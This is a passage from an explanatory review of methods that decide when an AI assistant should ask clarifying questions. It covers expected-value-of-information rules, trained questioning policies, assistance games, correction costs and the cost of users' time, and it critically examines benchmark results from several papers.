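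Two sample games show how the rule responds to the stakes when each question costs 0.05 and a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correct animal. In the animal game, the value of the best question fell from 0.26 at the first question to 0.05 at the eighth, so the assistant stopped there and correctly guessed an alpaca, with a stated confidence of only 55%. A version that waited for 90% confidence needed 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the diagnosis game, stated confidence in irritable bowel syndrome reached 90% after nine questions, so the threshold version stopped with the wrong diagnosis. The assistant that computed values kept asking because the best remaining question was still worth 0.70, and by question 13 it had switched to constipation.

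### Results on four tasks

Besides the two guessing games, Dong and colleagues tested flight recommendation and online shopping. In the flight task, the assistant sees five earlier choices by a user and must predict which of three new flights that user would prefer. The shopping task uses WebShop, a simulated online shop, but omits details such as size and colour from the requests. Another model, GPT-4o, scores the purchase from 0 to 1.

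The alternatives were to act at once, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when it had enough information, or to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The table gives the score after subtracting the cost of the questions, alongside that of the best alternative in each case. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

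| Model and task | EVOI rule, cost 0.01 | Best alternative | EVOI rule, cost 0.05 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, guessing games | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| GPT-4.1, flights | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Gemini, guessing games | 7.38 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Gemini, flights | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Gemini, shopping | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

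The score for the guessing games is the sum of the scores from ten animal games and one diagnosis. Dong and colleagues highlight the 14.14 in the first row and compare it with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But a fixed plan of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored 14.40, slightly above the 14.14. When questions carry such a small penalty, stopping early gains little.

The paper also claims that the EVOI rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its tables list only 17: the 12 above and five from a separate test of Gemini on the guessing games, each at a different cost. The EVOI rule is best or tied in 12 of the 17. Counting its three narrow losses in the table above as matches raises the total to 15.

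The other two defeats are clearer. Both come from the test at five costs, where the rule trailed the best alternative by 0.90 points at a cost of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. Its largest lead in that test was 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05. Dong and colleagues describe 0.05 as a high-cost setting in their abstract, although they also tested those two higher costs. The size of the lead is uncertain, because the table above shows a lead of only 0.26 for the same model, games and cost.

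The flight results are the most convincing. At a cost of 0.01, GPT-4.1 with the EVOI rule scored 0.36 before costs and asked 1.5 questions on average. The fixed plan needed four questions to match that score. The experiment also shows that telling a model to stop when it is ready isn't enough. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 asked almost 18 questions per animal, and at a cost of 0.05 it scored 2.89, compared with 9.07 for the EVOI rule.

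Some of the EVOI rule's advantage comes from asking better questions rather than from stopping at a better time. Gemini diagnosed 30% of patients correctly after a fixed ten questions, but 55% after an average of 7.6 questions under the EVOI rule. Stopping earlier can't explain that improvement. The EVOI rule selected the best of five questions generated with a different prompt, whereas under the fixed plan Gemini asked whichever question it produced first.

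### What "parameter-free" leaves out

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it doesn't require tuning a threshold for each task. This is convenient, and their comparison gives the alternatives an advantage by choosing the best threshold for them after seeing the results. But the method still needs a utility for each outcome and a cost for each question. They made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal and set the cost of a question at 0.01 or 0.05. They then scored every method with the same values they had given the EVOI rule.

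A designer who had those numbers could also calculate a sensible confidence threshold, as in the flight example. The EVOI rule makes this calculation unnecessary and can also account for how informative the available questions are. The designer still has to decide how much of the user's patience a correct diagnosis is worth.

The published tables score each version of the EVOI rule at both costs, so they show the effect of using the wrong one. Using a cost of 0.01 with GPT-4.1 when the true cost was 0.05 raised the score from 9.07 to 9.10 on the guessing games and from 0.25 to 0.28 on flights, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.49 on shopping. With Gemini, the wrong cost lowered all three scores, by 0.37 on the guessing games and by 0.01 to 0.02 on the others.

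These small differences are reassuring for a designer who can only guess the cost. They also suggest the computed values are rough, because knowing the true cost should usually help if the calculation is accurate. In the animal game, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 11.8 questions at the lower cost and 11.5 when each question cost five times as much.

### Asking about the blanks in a form

Many assistants act by calling software tools, each with a fixed list of parameters to fill in. SAGE-Agent, the system described in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), uses this structure to compute probabilities from the number of options still open for each parameter, instead of asking the model for them.

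Suppose the assistant has chosen a flight but doesn't know the cabin (economy, premium or business) or the seat (aisle or window). That leaves six possible bookings, which the assistant treats as equally likely, so its best guess has a 1/6 chance of being right. Learning the cabin would raise that chance to 1/2, a gain of 1/3, while learning the seat would raise it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. The assistant therefore asks about the cabin first.

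Suri and colleagues call this gain the expected value of perfect information because they treat the answer as a reliable constraint on the parameter. It equals the EVOI of an error-free answer when exactly the right tool call has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0. Under that utility, every mistake is equally bad, as in the booking problems of Ko and colleagues. If the form also had a field with ten meal options, the formula would rank the meal ahead of the cabin because the meal has more options.

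The system sets each question's cost at λ times the number of earlier questions about the same parameter, with λ = 0.5, rather than using a fixed cost per question. The first question about any parameter therefore has no cost. The system stops asking when its best guess is probable enough, when the best question's net value falls below a tenth of that guess's probability, or when it reaches its question limit.

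This cost prevents repetition. The system never asks a question with two possible answers twice, because the answer can never raise the chance of a correct call by more than 0.5. But the cost does little to spare the user a long series of different questions. If a parameter has k equally likely options, an answer multiplies the chance of a correct call by k, a gain at least as large as the current chance. That gain always exceeds the one-tenth threshold, so the cost never stops the system from asking about another blank field, even a trivial one.

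Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, their own benchmark, which has 92 tools for documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. They made some requests ambiguous by hiding up to three arguments of a working tool call and having GPT-4o write a request that left them out. A language model plays the user. The results below are for ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the assistant.

| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
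|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Active Task Disambiguation, based on entropy | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Prompting to anticipate ambiguity | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Basic agent with the tools' parameter lists in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The reported improvement of 7–39% is relative. In percentage points, SAGE-Agent leads the strongest alternative by 4.0 and the weakest by 16.9. The strongest alternative also had the tools' parameter lists, so the difference of 4 points and 1.2 questions comes from how SAGE-Agent uses them. With the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B, SAGE-Agent led the best alternative by only 2.1 points but still asked fewer questions than any other method.

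The cost term explains only part of the reduction in questions. In a smaller test on ambiguous requests, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the number of questions by 18%, whereas SAGE-Agent asked 46% fewer questions than the agent with the parameter lists. SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the original request already contained everything the tool needed. The alternatives asked two to three questions in that case, but a system that penalized the interruption itself should have come closer to zero.

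### Training a model to ask

Calculating values at every turn is slow. With five yes/no questions, Dong and colleagues' model has to generate a new belief estimate for each of the ten possible answers before it asks anything. The alternative is to train a model on simulated conversations to learn to ask when asking leads to better results.

STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024) was an early example. It simulated users with different personas, selected questions that made a response suited to the persona more probable, and trained the model on conversations containing those questions. The selection score measures the quality of the final response and includes no penalty for asking questions.

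*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) explains why ordinary training discourages questions. Human raters usually compare single replies, and a complete answer looks better than a question even if it answers something the user didn't mean. The paper's method instead compares outcomes, using one simulated user for each answer that human annotators considered correct for an ambiguous query. Each simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the method counts how many users got what they wanted. It does the same count for an immediate answer, and the model learns to prefer whichever satisfies more users.

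The cost of asking matters in this objective only as a tie-breaker, because the assistant answers immediately if asking would satisfy the same number of users. Suppose ten people send the same query, and an immediate answer would satisfy six of them while a clarifying question would satisfy seven. The assistant would ask, although all ten people must reply so that one more is satisfied. This amounts to asking whenever EVOI is greater than zero, without accounting for the user's time.

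The experiments used factual questions and three small models. The table shows Llama 2's F1 scores, which measure how well its answers match those the users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Share of queries with a question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0% | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on outcomes | 100% | 32.8 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 56% | 24.3 |
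| Asks equally often, but at random | 56% | 23.4 |

Training on outcomes produced useful questions but was much less successful at teaching the model when to ask them. The system that chose when to ask beat random timing by only 0.9 points. Randomly sending 56% of queries to the system that always asks and the rest to the one that always answers would give an average F1 of about 27.7, which is higher than the score of the system that chose when to ask. Part of that gap probably arises because one model had to learn both to ask and to answer.

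*CollabLLM* (2025) looks further ahead by simulating several possible continuations after each reply and scoring whole conversations against the user's goal. Any penalty for the user's effort must therefore be part of that score, so the designer must again decide how much effort a better result is worth. The user cannot easily change that decision later. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe that trained systems typically assume fixed costs, unlike REVOIR, where the user sets them.

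### Measuring a question's value by trying both

Training can also use the difference in utility between asking and not asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues a simulated conversation from a single point, several times with the assistant first asking a particular question and several times with it proceeding on its own. The user's hidden goal is the same throughout. Utility includes whatever cost the benchmark puts on interaction, so the difference in average utility between the two sets estimates the question's net value. A small controller model learns to predict this difference, and the assistant asks when the prediction is above zero.

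This measures something slightly different from EVOI. The standard calculation assumes that the assistant will make the best decision given the answer, but a language model may ignore or misread the answer. Paired continuations measure what the answer is worth to the assistant as it actually behaves. That value changes during training, as the assistant gets better at using answers and at managing without them. When the experimenters stopped updating the controller after its initial training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in all six settings tested.

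The experiments also included an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method, with thresholds tuned on validation data. Both methods used Qwen3-4B, a small model.

| Task | Untrained model | Prompted EVOI estimate | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 49.2 | 63.7 |
| Recognising when a request is incomplete | 65.7 | 71.9 | 84.0 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 31.7 | 35.0 |
| Telepathy, a game left out of training | 49.1 | 39.0 | 57.7 |

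The prompted estimate greatly improves performance on travel planning without training the model, but it worsens performance on the last game. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings of the study. This comparison shows that a small model benefits from training on measured values. It is weaker evidence about prompting a much stronger model, whose stated probabilities may be better.

### Whether the probabilities and simulated answers are accurate enough

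Every prompted calculation depends on the probabilities the model outputs and the answers it predicts. Dong and colleagues checked only the model's confidence in its top guess, and found that this confidence was more accurate for animals than for diseases. They didn't check the rest of the distribution or the predicted answers, both of which affect EVOI.

The animal game provides a further test because we can calculate a question's value. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes/no question that halves the list raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so its EVOI is 0.01. If each question costs 0.05, a correct one-step calculation favors asking only when fewer than 20 animals remain. With 15 equally likely diseases and a reward of 10, the first question is worth about 0.67, so asking makes sense from the start.

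GPT-4.1 nevertheless asked 11.5 questions per animal at that cost, so it must have overestimated their value. In the sample game, the first question had a computed value of 0.26 when the model's stated confidence in its best guess was 5%. With consistent probabilities, a yes/no question can't be worth more than the probability of the second most likely animal, which is at most 0.05 here. The game also allowed "maybe" as an answer, which raises the limit to 0.10. The stated confidence came from a separate prompt, so the two numbers may reflect different beliefs. Another possible cause is step 4 of the loop. If the model becomes more confident after every hypothetical answer, every question looks valuable.

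Overvaluing each question helped GPT-4.1. The game resembles the resort example, in which no single question is worth asking but a sequence is. Seven well-chosen questions, at a total cost of 0.35, can identify any of the 100 animals. GPT-4.1 kept asking after a correct one-step rule would have stopped, and it gained about 0.17 per game after costs. Gemini also overvalued questions, but it guessed only 15% of the animals correctly, after 4.2 questions on average, and lost 0.06 per game. At a cost of 0.20 per question, its combined score for the guessing games was −0.96, worse than if it had asked nothing. A one-step rule with accurate inputs can miss opportunities, but it can't lose on average by asking, so some of the inputs must have been wrong.

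Counting open parameters, as SAGE-Agent does, avoids stated probabilities but assumes that all options are equally likely. Most travellers fly economy, so an assistant that gives each of three cabins a probability of 1/3 will overvalue a question about the cabin. The approach does well to separate uncertainty that arises because the request leaves something open from uncertainty that arises because the task is too hard for the model. Only the first is a reason to ask the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same separation by prompting for two estimates, one of confidence in the action and one of uncertainty about the request.

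Trained policies don't need to state probabilities, but they inherit the faults of their simulated users. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, asking raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous queries. They conclude that questions can help a model find correct answers in general. A less favourable explanation is that the simulated user gave hints, because the experimenters had supplied it with the target answer to keep its replies consistent. They rejected replies that contained the answer word for word, but other replies could still hint at it. A real user who doesn't know the answer can't give such hints.

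A related risk is that a system learns the habits of one simulator, as Deng and colleagues' clarifier did when it learned that a vague question was enough. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues used different simulators for training and testing, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR an internal model of the user that differs from the test simulator. These precautions show whether a system can work with a second simulator, but people may also refuse to answer, misunderstand the question or change their minds.

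CLEAT has the same limitation because its experiments used only simulated users. Its training method would be hard to use with real ones, since it needs several continuations from the same moment with the same goal, and a person can't repeat a conversation without remembering the first one. With real users, an experimenter could instead decide at random whether the assistant asks its question or acts at once, then measure the difference in average results between the two groups. Comparing that difference with the EVOI the assistant predicted would test its belief, its simulated answers and its use of the reply together.

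## Acting first and letting the user correct

Most of the calculations so far treat the assistant's action as final. But a user who gets the wrong flight will usually complain, and the assistant can often change the booking. Acting is therefore another way to find out what the user wants, and asking a question is worthwhile only if it works better than acting first and letting the user correct any mistake.

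### The flight example with corrections

Suppose again that the user is price-minded with probability 0.6 and time-minded with probability 0.4, and that answers are always right. Suppose also that a user who gets the wrong flight always notices and asks for the other one. Let k be the utility lost when a correction is needed, including the user's time and any fee for changing the booking.

If the assistant books flight A, a price-minded user keeps it and a time-minded user pays k to switch to flight B. Either way the user ends up with a flight worth 1, so booking A first is worth 1 − 0.4k on average. Asking first is worth 1 − c, where c is the cost of the question. The assistant should therefore ask only if

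c < 0.4k

If the assistant asks first, every user has to answer, but if it books A first, only 40% have to correct it. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if a correction reduces utility by more than 2.5 times as much as a question does. If a question reduces utility by 0.05 and a correction reduces it by 0.1, the assistant should book A without asking.

If the booking is final, the assistant should ask whenever c is below 0.32, the expected regret of booking A. The two limits are equal at k = 0.8, which is what a time-minded user gains by switching from A to B. If switching costs more than that, the user is better off keeping the wrong flight, so the booking is final in practice. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask and when they act. In those terms, a k below 0.8 makes asking less attractive because it lowers the expected regret of acting from 0.32 to 0.4k.

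Corrections can also change which flight the assistant should book first. Suppose the user is price-minded with probability 0.55. If the booking is final, the assistant should choose B, because wrongly booking A does more harm. If the user can easily correct the booking, both mistakes carry the same penalty, k, so the assistant should book A, the flight that is more likely to be right.

When answers are right only 90% of the time, some users will still need to correct the booking after answering a question. Asking is then worth 1 − c − 0.1k, and the assistant should ask only if c is below 0.3k.

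### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a general model of this kind of exchange. The model is now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ, such as how much the human cares about price. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows the true one. Each sees what the other does. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

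In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what people want by watching them act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this leaves out useful ways of teaching. For example, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't show a robot where the spare coffee is. The person should instead explain the steps, while the robot asks what a button does and tries making coffee under supervision, even if the first cups are undrinkable. The best policy can mix questions and attempts in whatever way maximizes total reward.

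In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. Suppose all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand and the true value is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean a weak preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

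The assistant can learn from a correction in the same way. It learns more from "I prefer nonstop flights" than from "change it to flight B". How much it should learn from a reaction also depends on how the user would have reacted if they had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games. Suppose the assistant books flight A and hears nothing. If every time-minded user would complain, the assistant can be certain that the user is price-minded. If only half would complain, the probability that the user is price-minded rises from 0.6 to just 0.75.

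*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that an assistant that learns while helping can also focus on reducing the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a single POMDP, whose hidden states combine the state of the world with the value of θ. That POMDP is still hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier experiments mostly used small grids and about ten or fewer values of θ, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

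### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

REVOIR, the system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, applies this model to conversations. It assumes a fixed model of how users respond, so it doesn't plan for a user who deliberately teaches it. When answering an ambiguous factual question, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five possible intents and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The program turns the ratings into probabilities.
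2. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve each intent.
3. The model simulates how a user with each intent would correct the draft, then estimates the value of a revised answer.
4. The model proposes five clarifying questions, simulates a reply from each intent, and estimates the value of the answer it would give next. This value includes the chance of a later correction.
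5. The program asks the best question if its value after costs exceeds the value of answering now. Otherwise it answers.

The comparison uses two formulas:

V_act = R_act + E[VoI(action) − C(correction)]

V_ask = E[VoI(question) − C(reply) − C(question)]

R_act is the immediate reward of acting, C is a cost, and E is an average over the possible replies. "VoI" here means the whole expected value after the reply, so anyone who asked whenever VoI exceeded the question's cost would ask far too often.

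In the flight example, V_act should be 0.6 from users who accept flight A plus 0.4 × (1 − k) from those who correct it, which is again 1 − 0.4k. As a shortcut, the program estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely intent, which gives the correct 0.4 here. A second shortcut is to count the immediate reward from users who will reject the action, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues expect that reward to be close to zero.

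But flight A is worth 0.2 to a time-minded user. The program would therefore calculate the value of acting as 0.68 + 0.4 × (1 − k), or 1.08 − 0.4k. If a correction reduces utility by less than 0.2, this value exceeds 1, the best result possible, and the program wouldn't ask even if asking took nothing away from utility. The second shortcut works when a wrong answer is useless, but makes the program act too often when a wrong answer is partly useful.

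### Ambiguous questions with and without corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on a dataset introduced in *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each ambiguous query comes with several *conditions*, the unstated assumptions that would settle what it means. For example, one query asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. The experiment used a version with 2,000 queries, 200 of them for testing. A language model played a user with one condition in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

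In one version of the task, the assistant's first answer is final, while in the other the simulated user can correct an answer that misses the intended meaning. The cost function sets word limits for the user and the assistant and counts only words beyond them, so it penalises long messages rather than interruptions themselves.

With GPT-5.4-mini and final answers, two other methods came close to REVOIR's correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. One maximised information gain, and the other asked until entropy was low enough. The most detailed results are for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table includes ReAct, a common method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step.

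| Method | Questions, final answer | Questions + corrections, correctable answer | Correctness, final | Correctness, correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word limits | 1.94 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, medium word limits | 3.95 | 1.73 + 1.34 | 0.544 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, medium word limits | 5.32 | 5.66 + 1.25 | 0.540 | 0.577 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
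| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.541 | 0.568 |

When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions. Its total number of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven word-limit settings, but rose from 1.94 to 2.24 at the smallest. The total rose for every other method. This is good evidence that REVOIR's calculation responds to corrections in the right direction. However, the calculation accounts for only the next correction, and the simulated users made about 1.3 per conversation, so it probably underestimates how much correcting users will have to do.

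REVOIR's gains in correctness are small. Answering at once scored 0.495. At its smallest setting, REVOIR asked 1.94 questions and scored about 0.042 higher, a gain of about 0.022 per question. At its largest setting, it asked 3.6 more questions and gained only another 0.016. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that with final answers, REVOIR gave the best trade-off when the penalty per question was more than 0.008 on the correctness scale. But when the penalty is more than about 0.022, answering at once beats every REVOIR setting they tested.

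They also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned while using ReAct. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and the extra reasoning improved its answers only slightly and inconsistently. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into writing a better answer rather than deciding whether to ask.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered at once with more than minimal reasoning than when it used any of the interactive methods. It often covered several meanings in one answer. For the Santa query, it listed actors from four versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise length or answers to the wrong meaning, as long as the right answer was included. A short list may well be the best reply to a trivia question, since the user can find the right line in seconds, but an assistant that has to book one flight doesn't have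 this option.

### Cooking for users with hidden preferences

The second experiment used a benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) in which an assistant makes breakfast in a simulated house. The benchmark has eight tasks and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and on average 5.5 of them apply to a given task. A language model answers the assistant's questions, and small programs check which preferences the finished breakfast satisfies.

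Patel and colleagues also trained an assistant with a method called Reflection-DPO. A teacher model with access to the user's preferences chooses an action. If a question would make that action sufficiently more probable for the student model, the student learns to ask it. Otherwise, the student usually learns to copy the teacher's action.

The table shows the results for new users, whose preferences appeared neither in the training data nor in REVOIR's examples.

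| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model that may ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| REVOIR, no examples, beliefs about whole profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples, beliefs about single preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with examples, beliefs about single preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
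| Teacher that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users it had already seen, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and Reflection-DPO satisfied 44.1%. Across new and previously seen users, REVOIR led by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. The result for new users is the fairer test, because for previously seen users, REVOIR's prompt included the preferences of the user it was serving.

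Much of the improvement came from how REVOIR represents its belief. Without examples, it did no better than the untrained model when each hypothesis was a complete user profile. When it instead kept a separate probability for each preference, it improved by 16.5 points with almost the same number of questions. The rule for comparing asking with acting was the same in both cases.

The experiment provides little evidence about the cost of asking. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point of satisfied preferences. At that rate, closing the 9.5-point gap to the teacher would justify 190 questions, yet REVOIR stopped after two. It may have undervalued further questions, or the planner may have been unable to use the answers. The second explanation is plausible because the assistant that always asked did worse despite its 22 questions. The experiment also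 doesn't test learning by acting, because ADAPT has no corrections after the task and REVOIR had to finish asking before it started cooking.

### When users don't notice the mistake

The case for acting first depends on users noticing mistakes. Suppose a time-minded user notices that flight A has a stop with probability n, and otherwise takes the flight and loses 0.8. The assistant should then ask if

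c < 0.4 × [nk + 0.8(1 − n)]

If a correction costs 0.1 and the user always notices the mistake, a question is worth asking only if it costs less than 0.04. If the user notices only half the time, that limit rises to 0.18, so a question costing 0.05 becomes well worth asking.

An assistant can make its mistakes easier to notice. When GPT-5.4-mini answered the Santa query, it named the 1947 film, so a user who meant the 1994 remake could see the misunderstanding. The actor's name alone might not have revealed it.

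Each simulated user in the question-answering experiment had an exact intended meaning and checked every answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the simulated users' verdicts with those of human annotators, who read the same conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The two agreed on 72 of 89 answers, but the simulated users accepted 7 of the 15 answers that the annotators rejected. In another test, a simulated user declined 20% of requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR kept its advantage when answers were final. Nobody has yet tested REVOIR with real users who have to find the mistakes in their own tasks.

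*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Anthropic's Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. If one question per prompt could have prevented every objection, asking would have been worthwhile whenever a question burdened the user less than 46% as much as a correction. But users sometimes objected because the code had failed, which asking what they wanted might not have prevented.

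Baumann and colleagues also found that users typically caught errors only when they inspected the output. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, the commits introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The developers had accepted this code, so an assistant that took their silence as approval would have wrongly concluded that the code was sound.

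Corrections can be wrong too. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that research on correcting robots normally assumes the user's guidance is useful. If a user who cares most about price misreads the booking and asks for flight B, an assistant that always accepts corrections will replace the right flight with the wrong one.

Some actions can't be corrected. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Claude classified the actions from limited context, and the figure doesn't show how much was at stake or how hard the other 99.2% would be to undo. It does suggest that an assistant could ask before irreversible actions without interrupting users very often.

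More recent agents still rarely ask questions when a user only wants information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. In these cases, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, while no other model asked more than 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total across the benchmark, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. The agents did respond to explicit instructions about when to check. On tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

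## How to measure the cost of a question and compare it with utility

The rule for asking subtracts the cost of a question from its EVOI. In most of the systems described so far, the designers chose that cost themselves. A cost of 0.05 per question is good enough for comparing methods in a guessing game, but it doesn't estimate what a real person loses by stopping work to answer.

### What a question takes from the user

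The most obvious cost is the time it takes to read the question, think and reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three costs that matter for agents working alone on long tasks. A question interrupts whatever the supervisor is doing, it can hold up the task until the answer arrives, and too many questions make the supervisor trust the agent less.

These costs can vary separately. A traveller who is already typing to the assistant can answer "Nonstop or with a stop?" in two seconds, with almost no interruption or delay. If the same question arrives during a two-hour meeting, the answer still takes two seconds, but the traveller either loses track of the meeting or delays the booking.

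Recent studies with real users measure parts of this burden, though the ones below don't estimate the cost of a single question. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compares people's ratings with and without clarifying questions. Participants who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the response than those who weren't asked, but trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. If being asked is partly pleasant, the net cost of a question is lower than its time alone suggests. The mental demand of evaluating the response also didn't differ significantly, averaging 3.6 with questions and 3.8 without, but this rating leaves out the effort of answering the questions.

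Mental effort is hard to measure. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers read code with and without AI assistance. Their reaction times during the work, an objective measure of mental load, showed a clear effect of the assistance (p < 0.001), but two workload questionnaires did not (p = 0.18 and 0.16). The questionnaires may have missed a real effect because there were so few participants, but a designer who relied on them alone would have concluded that the assistance made no difference.

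Surveys of developers also disagree. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), participants reported a higher mental load on tasks that involved AI, and their comments suggest that the cause was switching between their own work and the AI. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31% of technical users said that AI agents increased their mental load, while 51% said that agents reduced it. Of the 67 answers about how respondents had lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output and 21% mentioned prompting, managing context and steering. These percentages don't show how much time each problem took. Neither study separates the agent's questions from the rest of the interaction.

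### A price per question, per word or per moment

The simplest cost function assigns every question the same cost. It needs only one number, but it ignores that answering "Nonstop?" takes less effort than listing all one's travel preferences.

A cost based on length corrects this. Suppose a user reads four words a second and needs 1.5 seconds to type a word. A 12-word question takes three seconds to read, and a ten-word reply takes 15 seconds to type. Because the reply takes longer, an assistant can save more time by offering two buttons than by shortening its question. However, a length-based cost is the same whether the user is waiting for the question or giving a presentation.

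A fuller cost function adds the moment t at which the assistant asks:

c(q, t) = I(t) + w · T(q) + l · D(t)

I(t) is the cost of interrupting the user at that moment, T(q) is the time needed to read and answer the question, and w is the value of each second of the user's time. D(t) is the expected wait for an answer, and l is the loss for each second the task is delayed.

Under this function, asking several questions together costs less than asking them separately. Suppose an interruption costs 0.04, each question costs another 0.01 to read and answer, and delay costs nothing. One question costs 0.05, but a second question in the same message adds only 0.01. If the second question has an EVOI of 0.02 given the first, it is worth adding to the message but not worth a separate interruption. If every question had a constant cost of 0.05, the assistant would leave it out.

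*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) had already made costs depend on the user's situation. It described LookOut, a Microsoft program that analysed the email a user had open and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could prepare the appointment, ask the user first or do nothing. Horvitz assigned each response two utilities from 0 to 1, one for a user who wants the service and one for a user who doesn't. These utilities include the cost of asking, so it isn't a separate term. The numbers below are illustrative.

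| LookOut's response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the appointment | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

With these utilities, LookOut should do nothing if p is below 0.23, ask if p is between 0.23 and 0.85, and prepare the appointment if p is higher. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action becomes worse when the user is concentrating on something else. Suppose concentration lowers the utility of an unwanted appointment to 0.1 and that of an unwanted question to 0.6. LookOut should then ask only if p is between 0.44 and 0.83. Concentration almost doubles the minimum probability for asking but hardly changes the minimum for acting without asking.

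Users could also set the two thresholds themselves, which would indirectly measure the cost of a question. At the lower threshold, the expected benefit of a wanted question equals the expected harm of an unwanted one. If a user wants LookOut to ask whenever p is at least 20%, then 0.2 × benefit = 0.8 × harm, so the user considers the harm of an unwanted question to be a quarter of the benefit of a wanted one. This works only if the user understands what a 20% threshold will mean in practice.

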